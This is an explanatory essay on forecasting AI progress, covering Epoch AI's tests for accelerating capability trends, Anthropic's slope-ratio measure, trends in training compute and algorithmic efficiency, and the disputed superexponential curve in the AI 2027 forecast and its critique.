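In April 2026, Epoch AI tested both kinds of trend in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using four measures of capability. Two were the ECI, with data from March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built a third from mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of a school competition, using the same statistical method as the ECI. The fourth was a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

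Epoch AI fitted eight trends to each measure. Here they are in order from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Trend | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, as chosen by BIC | Constant on each side of the break |
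| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at t0 |

The METR horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line in the table means exponential growth in the horizon, and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth. The smooth curves could bend only upward, so among the alternatives to the straight line, only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown.

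Each trend was tested on data from up to six months after the period it was fitted to. The earliest of these fitting periods ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch AI found strong evidence on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

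The reasoning split also relied on hindsight, since Epoch AI drew up its list of trends in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have improved quickly. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. The split describes what happened after the change, but it could not have predicted that change and cannot predict another. It is also unclear which change mattered, because over the same few months developers began to use more computation when running their models and more reinforcement learning in training.

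WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before the first reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

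### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses a broken line to watch for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It described the test in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the technical and safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) Anthropic starts from its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It keeps only the Claude models that set a new record, chooses a break date, and fits one line before the break and another after it. The result is the slope ratio:

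slope ratio = slope after the break / slope before the break

The ratio does not depend on the index's arbitrary units. The method follows *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the pace after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the pace before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

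A simple calculation shows why the ratio is so unstable. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Its slope was about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lay about 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 about 1.0. Suppose that the old slope is b, that the earlier models lay exactly on the old line, and that a new model lies e points above it, g years after the break. A line from the break to the new model then has a slope of b + e/g, so

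slope ratio = 1 + e/(b·g)

The table applies this formula to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later gave the model's score a 95% interval from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 points above it. That would put the model between 3.1 and 9.7 points above the old line.

| Time from the break to Mythos Preview | 3.1 points above the line | 5.8 points | 9.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
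| 4.5 months | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The same jump can look like a fivefold acceleration or a 20% one, depending on the break date and the measurement error of a single model. Anthropic acknowledges that the error bars are large. Most of its benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the company considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

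The size of the jump also depends on which period and which companies the baseline covers. Anthropic's old trend line begins with Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the break that Epoch AI found in the ECI. On Epoch AI's figures, the pace since April 2024 is about 1.9 times the earlier pace, even without Mythos Preview. By outside estimates, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic's earlier models had lagged behind the leaders on the ECI, so part of the jump could be Anthropic catching up.

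Later models helped to show whether the slope had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the old line, and in May Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, based on only 11 benchmarks. Neither model affected the slope ratio, because neither set a record. This is a weakness in the test, because several ordinary models can land on the old line after one unusually strong model without lowering the ratio.

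Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June with 161.3 points, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in about two months is almost exactly what the old slope of 13.6 points a year would give. At 28.8 points a year, the score would have been about 164, and at 67.4 it would have been about 170. Anthropic concluded that the old line had shifted upward once and that the gains were not compounding. The 95% interval for Mythos 5, from 157.3 to 165.4, rules out the steepest slope but not the slope of 28.8, which is roughly double the old one.

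Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, close to where the shifted line would have been. It was the first model in the Opus series to lie above the old trend. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not conclude that the slope had changed again. In November, METR estimated from internal data that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

### What to forecast after a break

A forecaster who accepts that the trend has a break still needs to choose a slope for the future, and the right choice depends on what caused the break. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations for the strength of Mythos Preview. The first is that it was a fluke or a case of catching up, in which case the old trend should continue. The second is an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future progress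 forward but could not be repeated at the same rate. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was much larger. The third is that AI is learning general skills for long tasks, and the fourth is that AI is making researchers so productive that each model speeds up the next. Either of the last two would keep the pace high or push it higher.

Todd found the first two most plausible and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were both above trend by about as much as Mythos Preview. A fluke would probably have faded, and a compounding process should have widened the gap, so by summer the evidence best fitted a one-off gain.

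The 2024 break raises the same problem on a larger scale. The earlier example of a one-hour time horizon that doubles every 4 months can show how much the forecasts differ. That doubling time corresponds to 15 ECI points a year, while the old pace of 8 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 7.5 months. The table compares three assumptions about what happens next.

| Assumption | 167 hours | 250,000 hours | Time between |
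|---|---|---|---|
| The new slope continues | 29.5 months | 72 months | 42 months |
| The old slope returns after 12 months | 45 months | 124 months | 79 months |
| Another break of the same size comes after 24 months | 27 months | 49 months | 22 months |

Extending the new slope needs the fewest assumptions. METR's faster trend has lasted about two years, and the forecast from 2024 data alone did much better in 2026 than the one based on all the data since 2019. But this approach relies on a short record from a period when developers were scaling up a new technique.

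Progress may return to the old slope because some of the gains can happen only once. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Developers could increase that time quickly at first, but further increases require many more chips. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases the amount tenfold each year, it will need the entire original budget after two years. From then on, the amount can grow only as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict a slowdown, but none had appeared by late 2026.

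People who expect further breaks can cite past ones. Other new techniques changed the pace of AI before reasoning models did, and Nagy and colleagues found that joined exponentials usually fit a century of information technology data better than a hyperbola did. The plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* rested on the assumption that no more breaks will ever come, which is a strong claim too.

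It is hard to estimate how often breaks occur. The ECI has one clear break in a little over four years of data. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, that record fits anything from one every nine months to one in more than a century. Their size is equally uncertain, and a future break could just as well be a slowdown. Assuming that breaks come regularly also produces roughly the same smooth curves as before. The time horizon follows a rough double exponential if each break multiplies the pace by the same factor, and the ECI follows a rough quadratic if each adds the same amount to the pace.

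### A possible measurement cause

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. Their agreement may not be independent confirmation of a real change, because both measures use different tests for recent models than for older ones.

The many new benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI, they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older benchmarks do, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. If the newer tests emphasize the strengths of reasoning models, those models' general ability will seem to have improved more than it has.

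METR's suite also combines different collections of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions from one collection, and most of the rest are longer projects from another. The overall score starts rising faster at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. A longer task may consist of many short steps, which magnifies small improvements. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill could then look like a break in the trend as models moved from the first collection to the second.

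This would also explain why WeirdML, which is a single benchmark throughout, shows no break. But the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because the change of tests coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and a real acceleration would leave much the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks that was neither too hard for the old models nor too easy for the new ones.

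If the break comes from the tests, the old slope is a poor basis for forecasts, because it reflects an older set of tasks rather than slower progress. The break also can't then serve as the main example in arguments that more breaks will follow. The most reasonable forecast would be to extend the new slope, at least until models master the current tasks and the tasks that replace them bend the trend again.

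## Trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is easier to measure than capability. An arithmetic operation in 2012 is the same as one in 2026, so changing tests cannot distort the trend. Even so, published estimates of how quickly training compute has doubled since 2012 range from every 3.4 months to over two years, because researchers chose different models and periods. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from the improvement that extra compute does not explain. To forecast capability, many forecasters multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and extrapolate the product.

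### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate, typically a third. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2017. The best-fitting exponential doubled every 3.4 months, which means it grew 11.5-fold a year. A later addendum covered systems back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012.

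OpenAI expected the trend could last several more years. The largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

Growth slowed almost at once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. The table extends OpenAI's exponential from AlphaGo Zero (about 2×10^23 operations, October 2017). The actual values for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

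| Model | Extrapolated operations | Actual operations | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1.1×10^26 | 3×10^23 | 370-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1×10^29 | 2×10^25 | 5,700-fold |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 3.4×10^31 | 5×10^26 | 68,000-fold |

The slope was too steep, and the starting point was also too high. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to simulate games, and its total was far above that of other systems of its time. A forecaster who started from it and assumed fourfold growth a year would still have overestimated GPT-4's training compute by a factor of 18. Starting from GPT-3 at the same rate gives about 10^25 operations for GPT-4, half the actual figure.

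### Three eras and their boundaries

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems and fitted separate exponentials to three groups:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

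Growth in training compute sped up around 2010 with the rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began to train a few models with about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these large-scale models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They were not confident that the models form a separate category.

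Some of these decisions hardly matter. Starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time of training compute for all models from 5.6 to 5.7 months. Lowering the threshold for "large-scale" models lengthens that group's doubling time from 10.3 months to at most 11.6.

The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time much more. Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 systems for September 2012 to December 2017, which is roughly OpenAI's period. OpenAI's small sample was therefore not the main reason for its fast estimate. They got 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022. A single line fitted to the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than for either part.

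This can happen because the two lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 operations, and the second begins at about 5×10^19, a twentieth as many. The AlphaGo systems raise the end of the first line, and the later data include many smaller models. A single line fitted across that drop rises more slowly than either of the two. The measured growth rate thus depends on which kinds of models are included as well as on how fast developers are scaling up.

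In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data and compared several curves by Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Across all notable models, a simple exponential scored best, with a hyperbola less than 3 points behind. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release, the simple exponential beat the hyperbola by 37 points but lost by 38 points to an exponential that slowed down around 2018. The data on the largest models are therefore strong evidence against hyperbolic growth in compute.

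Even in this larger dataset, two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, changed the slope. Growth after 2018 was 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them. Over five years, those rates give increases of about 390-fold and 1,300-fold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. The estimate includes little data on closed models since early 2025, because companies had mostly stopped publishing the relevant details by then. With that caveat, there is no sign that growth in training compute sped up in 2024, when growth in capability scores did.

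### Why compute growth has an end date

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while chip performance per dollar has, as noted earlier, risen roughly 1.5-fold a year.

Spending cannot grow several times faster than the economy for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require total spending to more than double each year.

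Suppose that spending is 1% of world output in 2027 and doubles each year, while the economy grows by 3% a year. Spending would reach 10% of world output after about three and a half years and all of it after about seven. The exact ceiling matters little, because a tenfold error in it moves the end date by only three and a half years. World output is a ceiling that doesn't have to be estimated from the spending trend, so it gives a much firmer basis for expecting an S-curve than fitting a logistic to early data. The main exception would be if AI made the economy grow much faster.

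Growth may slow before then, because the leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow little faster than the total.

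More recent figures suggest an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total computing power settles at that growth rate and the two companies keep quadrupling theirs each year, they will have 80% of the total in about three years.

Training time has a limit too. Training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, the point beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. If nothing replaced this source of growth, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could use more chips instead, but that would make spending rise even faster.

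### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a slowdown into a capability forecast. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, A·C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use research compute R:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−β)·R^λ

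Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by efficiency, A, gives its growth rate, k·R^λ/A^β, where R is research compute. For this rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as R^λ, so the long-run growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of research compute.

If training and research compute grow together, slower compute growth also reduces efficiency gains. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model their growth rates are proportional, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

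Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with nearly identical methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers considered this result consistent with the model but not decisive.

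The forecast uses OpenAI's projections, in which compute keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them takes place after the slowdown.

The delay to the one-month horizon now looks too long, because METR's faster trend would bring that milestone in September 2027, before the projected slowdown. The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with the proportional rule. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months. Horizons have since been doubling about every 3.6 months, while OpenAI's total computing power doubled only about every six months in 2024 and 2025. Some other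 change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, must have made horizons grow more for a given increase in compute.

A slowdown could still have a large effect on takeoff speed. In the earlier example, the horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 4 months. Suppose compute growth halves after 30 months and the doubling time rises to 8 months. The horizon still passes 167 hours in month 29 or 30, but it takes another 84 months, instead of 42, to reach 250,000 hours.

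This result depends on the assumption that only compute limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and keep accelerating progress without more chips.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency begin with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and training data. The error, called the loss, measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the form

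loss = a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, D is the amount of training text, and a, b, α and β are constants. To include better methods, they added a time term to each part. After t years, a network with N parameters performs like an older one with N·e^(g·t), and training text D counts as D·e^(h·t). Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every 0.693/(g + h) years.

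"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted an equation for loss to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on standard collections of text. In the paper's preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over nine years, those yearly gains would compound to between about 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

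Ho and colleagues also evaluated about 90 versions of the equation by leave-one-out cross-validation. The table gives the lowest average squared error for several of them:

| How methods improve | Error on left-out models |
|---|---|
| Effective size and data grow exponentially (preferred version) | 0.0486 |
| Same, with growth rates that differ between tests | 0.0485 |
| Same as the preferred version, but α and β also change over time | 0.0486 |
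| Only α and β change | 0.0630 |
| No improvement in methods | 0.0631 |
| Exponential improvement, with total compute in place of N and D | 0.7205 |

The last version gave halving times of one to five months, but cross-validation clearly ruled it out. The first three versions predicted equally well. Across the ten best versions, the median halving time was 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty about the equation made the interval considerably wider.

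Changes in the exponents α and β matter especially for forecasts, because they make the saving from better methods depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues found that these changes contributed little, so they kept the simpler version. But they warned that developers had introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. They also noted that none of their data showed a saving as large as the 22,000-fold total their trend implies.

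### Gains that depend on the scale of training

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by removing modern improvements from a small language model, one at a time and then together, and measuring how much more compute the model needed. The combined gain over an older design was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total was under 100-fold.

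They then trained models of different sizes and found that most of the gains did not grow with scale. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Extending these curves to typical training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the transformer. A better balance between network size and training data, whose benefit also grows with scale, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by a further 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two gains that grow with scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

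When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year even without new inventions, because the transformer's advantage rises with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays constant at twofold.

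The experiments are better suited than the historical data to separating the effects of methods and scale, but their numbers depend on a long extrapolation. The largest network had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimates are for training runs roughly a million times larger than the smallest runs in the fit. Better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the gap. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and most improvements in training data. The results make a single constant multiplier hard to defend, but the 88% figure is much less certain.

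Later papers accept that much past progress depended on scale but draw different conclusions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats this progress as an increase in the scaling-law exponent, so the saving grows with total compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not raise capability until developers have more compute.

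### What happens when compute growth halves

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth then halves in logarithmic terms, from fourfold to twofold a year, and efficiency growth stays the same, effective compute grows sixfold a year.

If efficiency gains do not depend on scale, they continue at threefold a year, and effective compute grows sixfold a year. If they depend entirely on scale, their logarithmic growth rate also halves, from threefold to 1.73-fold a year, and effective compute grows only 3.5-fold.

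The LSTM comparison suggests an intermediate case. Compute in that analysis grew 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% rise in efficiency means the gain was roughly proportional to C^0.35. If compute grows fourfold, this relationship contributes a factor of 1.62 to the threefold gain, leaving a factor of 1.85 that does not depend on scale. If compute only doubles, the scale-dependent factor falls to 1.27, and efficiency grows 2.35-fold.

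| Assumption | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 5.6 years |
| Slowdown, gains independent of scale | 2× | 3× | 6× | 7.7 years |
| Slowdown, gains partly dependent on scale | 2× | 2.35× | 4.7× | 8.9 years |
| Slowdown, gains fully dependent on scale | 2× | 1.73× | 3.5× | 11.1 years |

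All three assumptions about efficiency produce the same threefold growth before the slowdown, so a long record of steady compute growth cannot show which is right. Forecasters who multiply two constant growth rates assume, usually without saying so, that efficiency gains do not depend on scale.

Part of the effect of a compute slowdown can also arrive late. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suppose that T is twice as large as A when compute slows down. Effective compute grows sixfold a year, as if gains did not depend on scale, until A catches up with T after 1.7 years. Growth then drops to fourfold a year. A forecaster who checked the trend a year after the slowdown would see no sign of this second drop.

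The same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, they might respond to a slowdown in compute growth by looking for methods that help at a fixed scale. Efficiency gains would then hold up better than the last row of the table implies, even if nearly all past gains depended on scale.

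## Shrinking doubling times in the AI 2027 forecasts

The most disputed superexponential curve in AI forecasting comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI can do all of a leading company's coding by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. An accompanying timelines forecast explains why the group found such early dates plausible. On the disputed curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

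### The rule and its formula

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could then run 30 AI agents for every research engineer it employs, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast. The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. It extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, set that threshold at 10 years of human work, and a fellow forecaster set it at six weeks.

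Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and slower growth the remaining 10%. For the superexponential case, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* gives the rule in words: "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". An equation follows from it. If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, the first n doublings take

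t = T0 + T0(1 − a) + … + T0(1 − a)^(n−1) = T0·(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a

Solving for n and putting the result into H = H0·2^n gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H0·(1 − a·t/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 10%, so the horizon goes to infinity as t approaches T0/a and the bracket shrinks to zero. The rule is therefore a hyperbola with q = 6.6. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is at 45 months, in January 2029, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold.

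The table shows how long the rule takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds, in working hours, for different values of a.

| Cut in doubling time at each doubling | 250 hours (six weeks) | 20,000 hours (10 years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| 1% | 43 months | 68 months | 450 months |
| 8% | 32 months | 42 months | 56 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
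| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Reaching the higher one takes 28 months longer if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months longer if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The original forecast fixed this reduction at 10% in the superexponential case. In *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said he had picked the number crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable.

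In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One objection was that a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would give the same singularity date as 15 minutes. Under the formula, a model that started at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then pass 10 years and every other length within the next month.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argued that the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would then go with a first doubling of about 16 years. This argument addresses the nanosecond case but not ordinary measurement error. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, the measured doubling time would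 be the same, and the model would still reach its singularity after 45 months.

### The reasons for the curve

The forecast gave several reasons to expect shrinking doubling times, and titotal objected to each.

Companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after pretraining ended, and Grok 3 after one month. The forecasters counted this as a reason to expect an upward bend, but a shrinking delay makes past progress look faster than it was. Suppose a company finishes training two models 24 months apart, then releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The release dates are only 18 months apart, so four doublings of the horizon would appear to take 4.5 months each instead of six. The forecasters accepted that their argument was flawed.

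The AI 2027 forecasters also guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is between five and six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess roughly matches the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The critique questioned whether the guess holds for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for week-long jobs are common, while a year-long job usually needs somebody with years of experience. The forecast had no measurement of difficulty that could answer this question.

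A third reason was METR's faster trend since 2024. In titotal's view, a few recent data points could equally mean a new, faster exponential or a one-off gain. The AI Futures Project agreed that this evidence was weak and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

The main argument for shrinking doubling times, discussed earlier, is that horizons must eventually become infinite. In the original forecast, the authors mentioned this idea but doubted that horizons, as METR defines them, would ever become infinite. By December they had put it first among their arguments, although it gives no reason to assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less.

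### Two fits to the same data

To show how little the data constrained the choice, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's horizons, each with three parameters. With t in years from the start of the forecast, they are

H = 9.5 minutes × (1 − t/4.6)^(−7.9)

H = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

Two growth curves fit the past almost equally well. The first follows the AI 2027 rule, with an initial doubling time of 4.6 months and each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last. In the second, the number of doublings per year rises by 0.2 each year. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months.

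The first curve reaches 250 hours after 2.8 years and 20,000 hours after 3.6, a gap of nine months. The second reaches those levels after 4.1 and 6.1 years, a gap of two years.

### A speed-up inside the exponential case

The forecast also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and it applied this to every curve. The code measured progress in months at the 2024 pace. In Lifland's version, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. In between, the multiplier was

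V = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

where x is the fraction of the required progress already made. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so the code averaged V with 1 to get the overall pace. By the end, progress was 4.75 times as fast as in 2024, and a nominal doubling time of 4.5 months had become less than one month. The case labeled exponential was therefore superexponential in calendar time.

The table applies this speed-up to the time needed to reach 20,000 hours.

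| Curve | No speed-up | Speed-up as coded | Speed-up as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.5-month doublings | 73 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 19 months | 24 months |

On these figures, the speed-up alone shortens the wait by about as much as the 10% rule alone. With median parameters, the forecast's own dates were September 2028 for the exponential case and January 2027 for the superexponential case. These dates are 41 and 21 months after publication, slightly later than in the table, partly because the forecast included extra time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.

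The correction in the last column came out of the critique. By running the code backward, titotal found that it made research in 2025 about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3% to 30%. The authors traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, not the whole multiplier:

V = 1 + 0.1 × 75^x

The multiplier should have been 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median date back by nine months.

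### The guessed ceiling and the published graph

The second method in AI 2027's forecast began by fitting a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. The fit was used to estimate when AI would score 1.5, which AI 2027 took to be the level of the best human. AI 2027 guessed that the curve's ceiling was about 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve implied that AI had already nearly reached its maximum score, a typical failure of logistic fits to early data.

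The authors noted that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. However, the simulation used each forecaster's personal estimate rather than the fitted dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the logistic fit gave a range of about one year. The authors defended adjusting forecasts by judgment but agreed that the RE-Bench step added little, and later dropped it.

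The best-known picture of the forecast, a graph on the scenario's website, caused more confusion. Its label described a curve on which each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The authors later discovered that they had plotted a different curve from either of these. On the published curve, the logarithm of the horizon grew roughly as e^(0.395·t^1.15), which is slightly faster than a double exponential but has no singularity, because it is finite at every date.

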